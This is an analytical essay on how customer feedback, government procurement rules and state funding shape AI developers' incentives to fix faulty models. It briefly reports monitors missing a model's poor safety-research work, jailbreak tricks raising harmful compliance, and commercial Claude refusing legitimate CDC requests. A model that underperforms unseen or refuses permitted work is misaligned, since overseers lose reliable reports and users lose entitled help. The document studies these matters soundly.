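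Rules about where data may go can stop a customer from using an outside service, even one it trusts completely. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* describes Google's products as a way for organisations under such rules to use generative AI. Early adopters included three Singapore government bodies and KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company.

Customers also want a model that keeps working. A ship that loses its satellite link for an hour could not rely on a model that stops after 30 minutes without contact. Even with a perfect connection, an office that has built its procedures around one version may not want the developer to replace it overnight, since users have had time to learn that version's faults and an update that fixes one fault can introduce another.

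The last reason is distrust of the developer. Microsoft's *Azure for secure worldwide public sector cloud adoption* promises governments that they can process top secret data on their own premises under their "full operational control". The Pentagon's fear that a future version could be poisoned shows how hard it is to remove this distrust completely. A customer could protect itself by refusing all updates, but it would also miss every fix.

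### The customer who can still complain

A defender of the market argument could reply that the people using these systems still notice bad answers, can call the supplier about them, and can buy a different model next year. On this view, less feedback reaches the developer from a sealed system, but a developer that wants its contract renewed has a strong reason to ask what went wrong.

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says that the company built these models using direct feedback from government customers. One result was better handling of classified material, which commercial versions of Claude may refuse to work with. The customers evidently described the problem in enough detail for Anthropic to train a model that behaved differently.

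A large organisation may also be better than a member of the public at spotting a model's faults, because it can keep its own logs, employ testers and compare the experiences of thousands of users. Sometimes it can fix the faults too. Azure customers can save prompts and answers in their own accounts, use them to evaluate a model and fine-tune a version that nobody else can use. An insurance company whose model keeps misreading one type of claim form might correct the problem this way without telling OpenAI. The model OpenAI supplies to everyone would still have the fault, so the next insurer would encounter it too.

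The reply is strongest for private companies. A bank that runs a model on its own premises can remove the names from a bad answer and send it to the developer. It will usually want to, because it is paying for a tool that works. Its contract may restrict what it shares, but the bank can make an exception.

A government agency takes longer to leave an AI developer than a customer with a monthly subscription does. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and a new supplier may need a long security review before it can handle classified work. If the agency cannot explain why it left, the developer learns only that it has lost a contract.

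### Classified use

Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude's work for the Pentagon and other security agencies includes intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. A mistake in such work can seriously harm someone who has never heard of the model. In the example of the smuggling reports, the man whom the summary wrongly placed at the meeting might lose a visa or come under surveillance without learning why, so he could not complain about the error.

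The analyst knows more, but she could lose her job or face prosecution if she sent the reports to Anthropic. Her agency can pass on a cleaned-up account, and it has some reason to, because bad intelligence is useless to it. But writing and approving that account takes time, and the benefit comes months later, perhaps to a different office. The agency may also hesitate to admit, even to a supplier, that it acted on a false summary.

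Inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing and waste within American agencies, can examine classified work, and so can the intelligence committees of Congress. But they are mainly concerned with how the agency behaves, and they would have to learn about the faulty summary before they could ask about it. If they did, they would be more likely to change the agency's rules for checking summaries than the model's weights, though new rules could still protect the next person whose surname leads to an error.

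A lack of complaints from classified users is weaker evidence that a model behaves well than a lack of complaints from commercial users. An official can praise a model without revealing a secret, but the evidence of a failure may all be secret. Anthropic reported purely positive feedback from its government customers, and the simplest explanation is still that Claude works well.

### OpenAI's classified arrangement

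A developer can keep some role in classified work. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after its deal with the Pentagon, that its models would run only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI operates and can update. It would not put models on edge devices, such as drones that run the model on board. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would help the government, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop".

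OpenAI wrote that this design would let it independently verify that nobody crossed its limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If it works as described, OpenAI can see much more of how its models are used than Anthropic could. But the description is OpenAI's own, written before the system had a track record. OpenAI added on 2 March that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement, so the published terms do not cover some of the most secretive users.

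Classifiers that look for forbidden uses would probably not notice that a model had mixed up two men in a permitted summary. The cleared staff might be more useful. An analyst could show one of them the original reports on her own screen, and that person could work out what had confused the model and write harmless examples that produce the same error. The engineers could then study those examples, which would be much more useful than a one-sentence description, without any secret text leaving the building. This works only if there are enough cleared staff and analysts know whom to ask.

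It would also bring back the kind of vendor Hegseth objected to, one with a presence inside military systems and some power over how they run. The Pentagon accepted such a vendor in OpenAI, so it evidently did not object in every case.

### Feedback that leaves the content behind

A customer that will not admit the developer's staff can still send back information without sharing its documents, most simply as counts. Anthropic already studies ordinary use of Claude with a tool called Clio, in which a model summarises conversations and groups similar ones, so that staff can read about the groups without opening individual chats. A customer could run a similar tool inside a closed network and release only the totals. In Claude Gov's case the risk scores already exist, and the Pentagon could share a monthly tally. Anthropic would then know how often users made risky requests, but would learn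 nothing about wrong answers to safe ones.

Even a total can reveal something if a customer has only a few sites. Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, offers some protection. Suppose a developer wants to know how many of its customers' sites have had a particular fault. Each site privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the site answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the site tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

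A site with the fault will answer "yes" three times in four, and a site without it one time in four, so a single "yes" is weak evidence about whether that site has the fault. But the developer can estimate the overall rate. If *y* is the share of sites that answer "yes", the estimated share with the fault is 2*y* − ½. When 300 of 1,000 sites answer "yes", *y* is 0.3 and the estimate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

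With only 20 sites, the same proportion of "yes" answers would give a margin of error of about 40 percentage points, too wide to be useful. The technique therefore works for a product with thousands of private installations but not for one with a handful of secret installations, where the developer has the fewest other ways to learn about a fault. It also counts only faults that somebody has already noticed and described.

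Tests that the customer runs avoid the problem of small numbers. The developer can send invented tasks for the customer to run on its own system, and the customer needs to return only the scores. This would show whether a model behaves differently with the customer's tools and settings, and the customer could repeat the tests after every change. The Pentagon's own tests of Claude probably resemble its real work more closely than anything Anthropic could write. But invented tasks can miss failures that nobody thought to test for, and a failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions will rarely appear in a test of a few thousand.

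Automatic reports can also miss faults. OpenAI found that its monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research. If the same fault had appeared on a closed network, OpenAI would have learned of it only if a user there recognised it and was free to describe it.

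## What civilian agencies ask for when they buy AI

Civilian agencies have fewer secrets than the Pentagon and often use AI through ordinary cloud services, so a developer could in principle learn a lot from them. The harder problem is that the officials who set the terms of a purchase are usually not the people who use the model, and neither group is affected by most of its mistakes.

Suppose a federal agency buys a language model to summarise medical evidence in disability benefit claims. An examiner reads each summary and decides whether the applicant qualifies. If the summary leaves out a specialist's letter, the applicant may lose months of income. She did not choose the model, may not know the agency uses one, and cannot take her claim elsewhere.

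### Who writes the criteria

The office that handles claims describes the job it wants done. A contracting officer, who has the authority to sign and end contracts, turns that description into a purchase. Most of the other criteria come from higher up.

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-22, on buying AI, tells agencies to avoid getting locked in to one vendor, to stop vendors from training on non-public data without permission, and to prefer American products. M-25-21, on using AI, sets stricter rules for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The disability tool would probably count as one, so the agency would have to test it before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and let applicants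 have a person review a decision against them. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements but must give written reasons.

President Trump added a political requirement in July 2025 with an order on "woke AI". It aimed to keep agencies from buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas", in the words of Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). OMB's guidance on the order, issued that December, requires vendors to document and disclose more about their models and asks them to give users a way to report answers that break the order's principles. An examiner could presumably use the same channel to report a missing letter, though it is meant to catch bias.

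The examiner and the applicant have little part in this process. Members of the public can comment on proposed contract terms, but a vendor has far more reason to read 50 pages of procurement rules than someone who may apply for a benefit next year.

### The contract clause of September 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use. On 28 September 2026 it issued a standard clause for purchases of large language models, effective 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's regulations that the agency can apply before formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November.

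The clause applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It would cover the disability tool if the agency bought it through GSA. It generally does not cover a contractor that uses a model only for its own back-office work.

GSA considerably changed its position on the limits vendors set on the use of their systems while it was drafting its AI clause. It published the first draft in March, just after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". That draft would have required contractors to grant an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful government purpose, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). Companies objected to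 much of the draft, and in June GSA limited the licence to the purposes and scope of each contract.

According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the September clause still overrides a vendor's policies and terms of service wherever they conflict with it. Under that wording, a vendor's usage policy might still bind an agency on points the clause does not address, so civilian buyers seem to have settled for less than the "any lawful use" term that Hegseth required in military contracts.

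GSA also softened the language on truth and politics. The June draft required a contractor to ensure that its model was truthful and expressly banned building in partisan or ideological bias. The contractor now has to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when someone asks it for facts or analysis. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.

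A promise of reasonable efforts is easy to keep. The disability tool could leave out one letter in 50 even if its maker had trained it carefully by any ordinary standard. The government can also still object to a model's political content, because it reserves the right to run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It may suspend the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the problem.

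Contractors do have to report changes, and Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists the deadlines. For example, a contractor must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model, and must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safeguards, makes its answers less truthful or increases bias. An ordinary subscriber may find out about such a change only when the answers get worse.

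Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that people who had commented on the drafts were partly relieved by the result but still worried about how it would work in practice.

### What agencies check and what they take on trust

Federal buyers check some of their criteria thoroughly before they buy and rely on the vendor's word for others.

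| Criterion | What the buyer asks for | What it can establish before purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Authorisation of the cloud service; reports of incidents within 72 hours | A great deal, through an outside assessment of the service |
| Price | A low price across the government | Everything, at least for the first contract period |
| Political neutrality | Reasonable efforts at objectivity; documents about the model | Mostly what the vendor discloses, unless the agency runs its own tests |
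| Freedom from vendor limits | Priority over the vendor's terms; data in formats that other services can use | The written terms, but not every request the model will refuse |
| Accuracy | Reasonable efforts | Little, unless the agency tests the model on its own work |
| Safety | Human oversight; notice of weaker safeguards | Little, although high-impact uses require a test before deployment |

Security gets the most careful check. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services so that each agency does not have to start from scratch. An assessor checks things like who can access the data, how the service encrypts it and what happens after a breach. The clause generally confines government data to agreed premises or services that have passed this review. In June 2025, Claude received FedRAMP High authorisation and the Pentagon's approval for sensitive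 unclassified work.

The benefits agency would learn from a FedRAMP review that its applicants' records were reasonably safe from thieves. It would not learn that the model leaves letters out of its summaries, because the review covers security and not the quality of the model's work.

M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact systems before using them. The test could reveal this, but the agency may already have signed the contract by then. The quality of the test is also up to the agency. A few dozen tidy sample files would probably miss a fault that appears only when a scanned letter is crooked or a claim runs to 300 pages.

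Price is easy to compare, and in August 2025 GSA announced agreements that brought it close to zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their models for an introductory price of $1, and Google offered its Gemini models for an introductory 47 cents per agency. An agency that paid $1 had little leverage from withholding payment, but the vendor presumably hoped to charge more at renewal, so it had a reason to please the agency's staff in the meantime.

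The penalties in the clause also depend on price. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor may have to pay some of the cost of removing the model. GSA capped that liability at 25 per cent of the order's value, so a contractor could owe at most 25 cents on a $1 order.

### The refusals at the CDC

The commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), probably because a model trained for the general public cannot easily distinguish an agency's requests from a stranger's. A question about how a virus spreads may be routine at a public health agency but worrying from a stranger, so the model may refuse both. Anthropic said that, after learning of the problem, it made Claude usable "in a manner appropriate to the CDC's mission and expertise", which could mean it changed the model, the filters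 around it or the terms of access.

The CDC's complaint met all four conditions of market discipline, but the agency asked for a model that refused less. That was probably the right outcome for the CDC, and safer models sometimes do refuse less, because refusals can also cause harm. Still, users will complain far more often about refusals than about a model being too willing to help them.

### How a complaint from the benefits office would travel

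The examiner in the hypothetical case might notice the missing letter, particularly if she still looked at the original files. The clause would help her find out what happened. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that a model that works in several steps must give the government a summary of the steps it records. The summary might show that the model had retrieved 11 of the 12 documents in the file and never opened the specialist's letter. She would learn less if the model had opened the letter and ignored it, because the clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

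She would then have to report the fault through several organisations. Her agency may have bought the tool from a software company that built it around another developer's model. The clause makes that company responsible to the government even though it may not control the model, so it has a good reason to pass her complaint on to the developer.

The developer could not train on the failed summary. The clause forbids contractors to use government data, including what the model produces, to train or improve a model unless the contract expressly allows it. This protects applicants, who gave the government their medical records to claim a benefit, not to improve a commercial product. Much like Anthropic with the confused intelligence summary, the developer would have to invent similar documents and hope to reproduce the fault.

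The agency could instead pay for a custom version that reads its files properly. Under the clause, the contractor may not freely sell that version to others. When the contract ends, the contractor must also delete the version's fine-tuned weights unless the contracting officer tells it otherwise in writing. The next agency might therefore have to pay for the same fix again.

The clause lets contractors keep improvements that do not contain, derive from or reveal government data, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains. For example, if engineers learned that their model handles crooked scans badly, they could presumably collect crooked scans from elsewhere and fix the problem for all their customers.

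### When the president cancels

The contracting officer can choose another product at renewal, and the clause makes switching easier than it used to be. Contractors must help export government data in standard formats and must not impose restrictions that seriously obstruct a move to another service. An agency that can switch easily has more influence over its vendor, which was the aim of M-25-22.

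The largest known withdrawal by civilian agencies followed President Trump's instruction of 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and had nothing to do with renewal. The August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the agencies responded.

The same day, GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its shared AI service for agencies. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, blocked Claude immediately. State Department staff received an internal instruction "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down an internal request to authorise Claude. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access.

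In Judge Lin's account, the agencies made these decisions because the president had instructed them to, not because Claude had given wrong answers. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, disabled its enterprise version of Claude. On 2 March it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency judging a product on its quality would normally work out what depended on it before switching it off.

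The people who train Claude could not learn from this withdrawal how to make a better model. But AI companies could see from it that a good record with an agency's staff might not protect their sales if they quarrelled with the president. A company could respond by avoiding public disputes, or by training its models to be more careful about offending whoever is in power, but neither would help the applicant whose letter went missing.

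The president's order is not useful as feedback about the model. A defender of the order could fairly say that an agency's staff have no right to a favourite supplier, but that argument is about who should decide, and Judge Lin found this particular order unlawful.

Quality did eventually have some influence on agencies' decisions. NASA cut off at least some access to Claude around the beginning of March. In April, news reports cited in the court's order said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, and that OMB was preparing rules to let agencies use it.

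### What a public buyer can demand

Governments can ask for things that most private customers cannot. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot accepts the vendor's terms or goes without. GSA can override a vendor's standard terms, insist on an audit trail, and demand a month's notice before a contractor replaces a model. OMB can require agencies to test a system and offer human review to the people it affects, including those who have no contract with the vendor. If agencies used these powers well, public purchasing could discipline AI more effectively than ordinary customers do.

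The European Commission's model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI go further in some respects. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version includes duties on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. It also lets the public body have the supplier's compliance audited and requires the supplier to help explain to an affected person how the system reached a particular result.

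The benefits applicant would gain more from that last duty than from anything in GSA's clause. GSA's clause gives rights to the government, so the applicant has to rely on M-25-21 and the ordinary law on appeals. But the European clauses are voluntary and a public body can leave them out, while GSA's clause goes into every contract it covers. The explanation would also be limited, because a supplier can show which documents a language model retrieved, but nobody can yet reliably say why the model gave one more weight than another.

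American civilian agencies may not be using their powers fully. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that only five of 20 agencies had given complete information about every AI use in their inventories. That finding predates the current rules and concerns record-keeping, but an agency cannot test AI that it does not know it is using. The speed of the removals in 2026 also suggests that performance reviews had little influence on which models agencies kept.

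The drafting of GSA's clause gives a mixed picture of the government's bargaining power. After receiving more than 75 comments over the summer, GSA no longer required contractors to ensure truthfulness, only to make reasonable efforts toward it. It had already agreed in June that contractors need not disclose their model weights or trade secrets. Vendors had some good arguments, since no developer can guarantee that a language model will always be truthful. Yet GSA kept the right to test models and to suspend them whenever it likes, which few private customers could get. The value of those rights will depend on whether anyone funds the tests.

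Appeals could supply some of the missing evidence at little cost. If the applicant wins an appeal, she gets her benefit, but the model stays the same unless somebody connects her case to the summary. An agency could record which decisions relied on the tool and compare how often appeals overturn those decisions and others. If appeals overturned 15 per cent of the decisions that relied on the tool and 10 per cent of the others, and the agency had checked that the two groups of claims were similar, it would have good reason to examine the summaries. It could give the contractor both percentages without sharing any medical records.

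## Developers funded or owned by governments

Some governments buy models and also fund or own a developer. Such a developer can lose customers without losing much income, so complaints may have less influence on its decisions. Economists studied this problem in state factories and public hospitals long before language models existed.

### How a soft budget weakens the pull of customers

A firm normally has to cover its spending from its earnings. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), the Hungarian economist János Kornai wrote that this budget constraint softens when another institution, typically the state, will pay for the excess, for example through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit, and that the firm then responds less to prices.

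*The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector* (Kornai, 2009) describes a budget as soft when managers expect to be rescued, so a single rescue is not enough to make it soft. If managers believe that someone will save them, they act on that belief, whether or not it is correct. They may believe it because they have seen others rescued, because nobody could replace them, or because they have friends in government. Kornai expresses the strength of this belief as a probability between 0 and 1.

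His evidence comes from Hungarian hospitals. He followed 42 that were in financial trouble in mid-2002, and 36 of them received significant outside help that year. None closed or merged until 2007, when five did. A large rescue programme in 2002 covered 30 hospitals, 16 of which had already benefited from a similar programme in 1996.

A hypothetical example shows how expecting a rescue affects an AI developer's decision to repair its model. Suppose the developer spends $100 million a year and has 500,000 users who each pay $200 a year. Its model becomes careless and half the users leave, so the developer loses $50 million a year. Retraining the model would cost $20 million of the developer's own money and bring the users back. Without a subsidy, the repair is worthwhile.

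Now suppose the managers think there is a 90 per cent chance that a ministry will cover the loss. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of only $5 million, so the $20 million repair no longer pays, even though the users are just as unhappy as before. If *p* is the chance of rescue, doing nothing has an expected cost of 50 × (1 − *p*) million dollars, and the repair pays only if *p* is below 0.6.

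A fixed grant can have a similar effect without any rescue. If the developer received $80 million a year from the government and only $20 million from its users, losing half its users would cost it $10 million a year, again less than the repair. Nobody would cover the missing $10 million, so the developer would have to cut spending, and its budget would not be soft in Kornai's sense. But its users would supply too little of its income for their departure to force a repair.

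### Apertus and its users

Apertus is a Swiss family of open-weight models developed by two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The ETH Board, which supervises both universities, set aside 20 million Swiss francs for the wider Swiss AI Initiative from 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* says that the initiative also started with over 10 million hours of computing time on specialised AI chips and that it receives money from industry partners and donors.

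This arrangement is closer to the fixed grant than to an open-ended rescue. The board's funding does not depend on how many people use Apertus, but the current allocation ends in 2028.

Users had good reasons to look elsewhere when the first version of Apertus came out in September 2025. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that some called it "unusable". Federico Magnolfi works at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds on Apertus and likes it for translation, but even he estimates that it was about two years behind the best American models at launch. People downloaded Apertus more than four million times within a year, though downloads don't measure regular use. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derivatives.

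The Swiss team that develops Apertus released version 1.5 in July 2026 and is training Apertus 2.0, which it plans to release in 2027. A start-up two years behind its competitors, as Apertus is, might well have run out of money. The project uses a significant share of the public computing power available for research, and its community lead acknowledges that people disagree about whether it should. Other Swiss researchers who want those chips may therefore put more pressure on the project than dissatisfied users do.

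Still, the developers did respond to users. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, says in a statement published by CSCS (2026) that version 1.5 incorporates feedback on the first release. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested both versions in a chatbot that answers questions about the city. It found that the new one gives more useful answers, follows instructions better and is more likely to decline when it lacks information. Apertus still lagged behind commercial models on the point that matters most to Liip, whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip has not used Apertus in client work and runs the main version of the chatbot on an OpenAI model.

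Academics have their own reasons to fix a bad model, since their names are on it and they want other people to build on their work. But the Apertus team lacked a good way to find out what went wrong, because most people run the model on their own machines or through another company, and their conversations never reach the universities. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* says that the big AI companies have plenty of everyday feedback, which open models lack.

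In September 2026 the team, which has no paying customers, found a way to get some of the information that customers provide. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, offers Apertus 1.5 in its AI assistant, Lumo. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the researchers will use voluntary feedback from Lumo's users to improve the model. Users who expressly agree share their chats in anonymised form. People who choose a Swiss model in a privacy-focused app and then agree to share their chats are not typical users, but the researchers can at least read the conversations that went wrong.

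### Falcon and TeleChat

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government, makes the Falcon models. Anyone can download Falcon 2, released in 2024, so TII loses little direct revenue if few people use it. Whether the government still considers the work worthwhile matters more to TII.

The *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) describes a permissive licence with an acceptable use policy. TII cannot see what people do with copies on their own computers, so the policy will mostly restrain those who already intend to follow it.

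TeleChat comes from China Telecom, a state-owned telecoms company. According to the summary of the *TeleChat Technical Report* (2024), the company trained models with 3, 7 and 12 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to match human preferences. The summary lists tests of language understanding, mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge, but no safety tests. China Telecom publicly released the two larger models, along with code and part of the training data.

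If few people used China Telecom's TeleChat model, the company could keep paying for it out of phone and internet subscriptions, much like Google paying for an unpopular product out of advertising. This cross-subsidy would not require a government rescue. China Telecom answers to the Chinese state, its controlling owner, but it is also listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and private shareholders may object if the model loses money for years.

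The state may be slower to object. *Soft Budget Constraints and State Capitalism* argues that officials often keep a failing state firm going and hope it recovers, because privatising it would mean admitting their own failure. An official who had backed a national AI model might make the same choice. However, China Telecom is a large telecoms business, and nothing suggests that TeleChat could endanger it.

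### What governments want from a national model

A government that pays for a model usually wants something that ordinary customers would not pay enough for. In Switzerland this includes support for more languages. About 40 per cent of the training data for the Swiss model Apertus is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated 10 per cent for current models in general. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Apertus* that the first version translated between German and six varieties of Romansh better than Llama 3.3, a Meta model of the same size. Only a few tens of thousands of people speak Romansh, so a company seeking profit would have little reason to work on it.

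This can also make a model safer for people whom the market neglects. Most safety work focuses on English, and users can sometimes get a forbidden answer by translating the question. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus for harmful answers in 12 languages, including Bengali, Serbian and Thai. On questions about crime, the larger model's scores ranged only from about 38 to 44 (lower is better), so its safety was similar in English and the other languages. The tests covered a small part of the 149 languages in the later phase of its training.

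Switzerland also wants to be independent of foreign AI. Imanol Schlag, another of the project's leaders, told an audience in Zurich that the country could not count on access to it. Blick gives the example of Anthropic blocking Claude in June 2026 because of American export controls. A buyer worried about losing access may accept a weaker model that it can run itself. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without relying on a commercial provider. Its staff can complain about a bad translation, but they have fewer alternatives if they insist on keeping documents in-house and knowing how the model was made.

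Developers that governments fund for prestige have a reason to seek high rankings. The Falcon 2 report thanks the company Hugging Face for promptly evaluating the models on its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. A minister can understand a high ranking immediately, whereas it takes months of use to learn that a model loses track of long documents. Private companies like good rankings too, but those with paying customers also hear from the people who find the weaknesses.

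### Political content and China's rules

China is the clearest example of a state selecting for political content, but it does so mainly through regulation rather than ownership. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to any company that offers such a service to the public in mainland China, including state-owned China Telecom and private developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

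The measures require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". Prohibited content includes material that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. It also includes material that many countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

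A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report it to the authorities. The rules also require a channel for public complaints. These requirements supply the observation, transmission and strong incentive that market discipline relies on, and they put pressure on the model's disposition as well as the filters around it.

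A technical standard from February 2024 set numerical thresholds for the security assessment. At least 90 per cent of a model's answers to a sample of test questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a list of those it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the questions on another list, which includes some about China's political system and history. This limit gives users some protection, since a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse every question that sounds political.

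But government rules can also prevent a developer from acting on what its users want. Suppose a student asks a Chinese chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and complains that it refused to answer. The developer may agree that a full answer would be more useful, but it could lose the right to operate if it gave one. More competition would not help her, because every legal competitor faces the same rule.

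The measures do not cover a model that an organisation develops and uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. If a developer used the same model both for a public service there and for uses the measures do not cover, political training could still remain in the weights.

Switzerland also gives its model some political guidance. The Apertus team wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" and used it when training the model to discuss controversial subjects. But the team published the charter and its training methods, and other Swiss developers are free to ignore them.

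### More openness and more people to answer to

Public funding can make a developer easier to hold to account. The Apertus team publishes its model's training data, code, intermediate versions and final weights. If Apertus gives a strange answer about a medicine, an outside researcher can search the training data for the cause, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for ChatGPT. AI Singapore used Apertus for one version of its Southeast Asian models, partly because of this openness.

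An open developer may still explain its work poorly. *Apertus v1.5* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, grades the summary of training data that accompanies version 1.5, giving it 54 per cent for transparency (a C) and 61 per cent for usefulness (a C+). The summary received full marks on several sections but almost none on data collected from the web by software, because it said that the developers had used such software but didn't explain how. A specialist can still examine the data itself, but a member of the public would have to rely on the summary.

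Swiss and European law also gives rights to people who have never used the model. *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quotes the model's terms of use on requests to delete personal data. The developers regularly publish a file based on these requests, and anyone who runs Apertus can use it to filter the model's output. So a man whose address appeared in the training data can request its deletion and get some protection, even though he is not a customer. The developers strongly advise those who run the model to install a new filter every six months, but have no technical means of enforcing this.

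Parliament puts less pressure on the model itself. Swiss legislators approve the universities' funding and can ask why some of it went to Apertus, but they are unlikely to notice that the model invents citations. They would be more useful if newspapers had already reported a serious failure. The same institutions provide much less protection where the government controls the courts and the press.

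### Private laboratories that live on investors' money

Private laboratories do not depend entirely on customers either. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more than they earned for much of their history, and investors covered the difference. By Kornai's definition, a budget can be soft no matter who covers the shortfall, as long as managers expect someone to cover it.

Unlike a ministry, investors usually want the developer to have future customers. Suppose they value the developer in the earlier example at ten times its yearly revenue of $100 million. If half its users left, its value would fall by $500 million, and it might be unable to raise more money. Its managers could therefore care even more about losing users than they would if the company relied only on this year's sales.

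However, investors will notice some faults more easily than others. They can see user numbers and revenue, so they will be able to tell when a model drives people away. They will have more trouble seeing that a popular model flatters its users or harms people who never pay for it. Their money also lets a company offer a service below cost, and people may tolerate more faults in something cheap or free.

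A laboratory may also come to expect help from the government. Kornai lists being indispensable as one reason a firm might expect a rescue, and this applies to private firms as well as state-owned ones. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that even a developer whose models the government wants cannot count on being rescued.

### Whether state-backed models behave worse

The Apertus team tested the first version of its model alongside other developers' models, which allows a rough comparison of public and private ones. One test, HarmBench, is a set of harmful requests about subjects such as biological weapons, cybercrime and harassment, some worded to trick the model. Its score is the percentage of attempts that produce harmful output, so lower is better. Another test, BBQ, uses English questions to detect social stereotypes, and a higher score is better.

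| Model | Backer | HarmBench | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public universities | 31.9 | 67.4 |
| ALLaM 7B | Saudi government | 7.0 | 57.7 |
| EuroLLM 22B | Consortium with EU funding | 8.0 | 66.3 |
| Salamandra 7B | Public supercomputing centre in Barcelona | 14.5 | 63.9 |
| Teuken 7B | Project with German government funding | 45.3 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 49.4 | 74.5 |
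| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 38.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 12.0 | 78.4 |

The HarmBench results do not support the idea that state-backed models behave worse. ALLaM and EuroLLM had the lowest scores of these eight, and Google's model had the highest. On BBQ, every publicly funded model did worse than every private one. That could mean their developers paid less attention to bias, but a weaker model may also misread the questions, and most of the publicly funded models here are small.

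A larger problem with the comparison is that Google, Meta and Alibaba gave these three models away. They are not the products that paying customers use every day, so they may also have escaped much of the market's discipline. A fairer test would compare state-backed models with services such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Apertus also shows that a poor score need not come from weak incentives. When people asked it directly for something harmful, it complied 10.3 per cent of the time, compared with 24.7 per cent for Llama 3.3. Its rate rose to 36.2 per cent when the requests used tricks that people had devised to get round a model's refusals. The team had decided not to train Apertus to resist such tricks, because anyone with the weights can remove that training, and relied instead on the safeguards of whoever runs the model. A private developer of open-weight models could reasonably make the same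 decision.

The team also tested Apertus by hand for dangerous answers about weapons, false medical claims and help with propaganda in less common languages. It found room for improvement but no reason to delay the release. The developers were testing their own model, as OpenAI and Anthropic often do. They also set up a page where anyone can report a bad answer.

For now, the claim that state backing makes models behave worse rests on an argument about incentives. These tests measure a model once, while the soft budget constraint concerns how a developer responds to complaints. To test the claim, researchers could record the faults users report and compare how long public and private developers take to fix them. The Apertus team could start by checking which faults reported in version 1.5 of its own model remain in version 2.0.

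## Open-weight models altered by others: DeepSeek R1 and its derivatives

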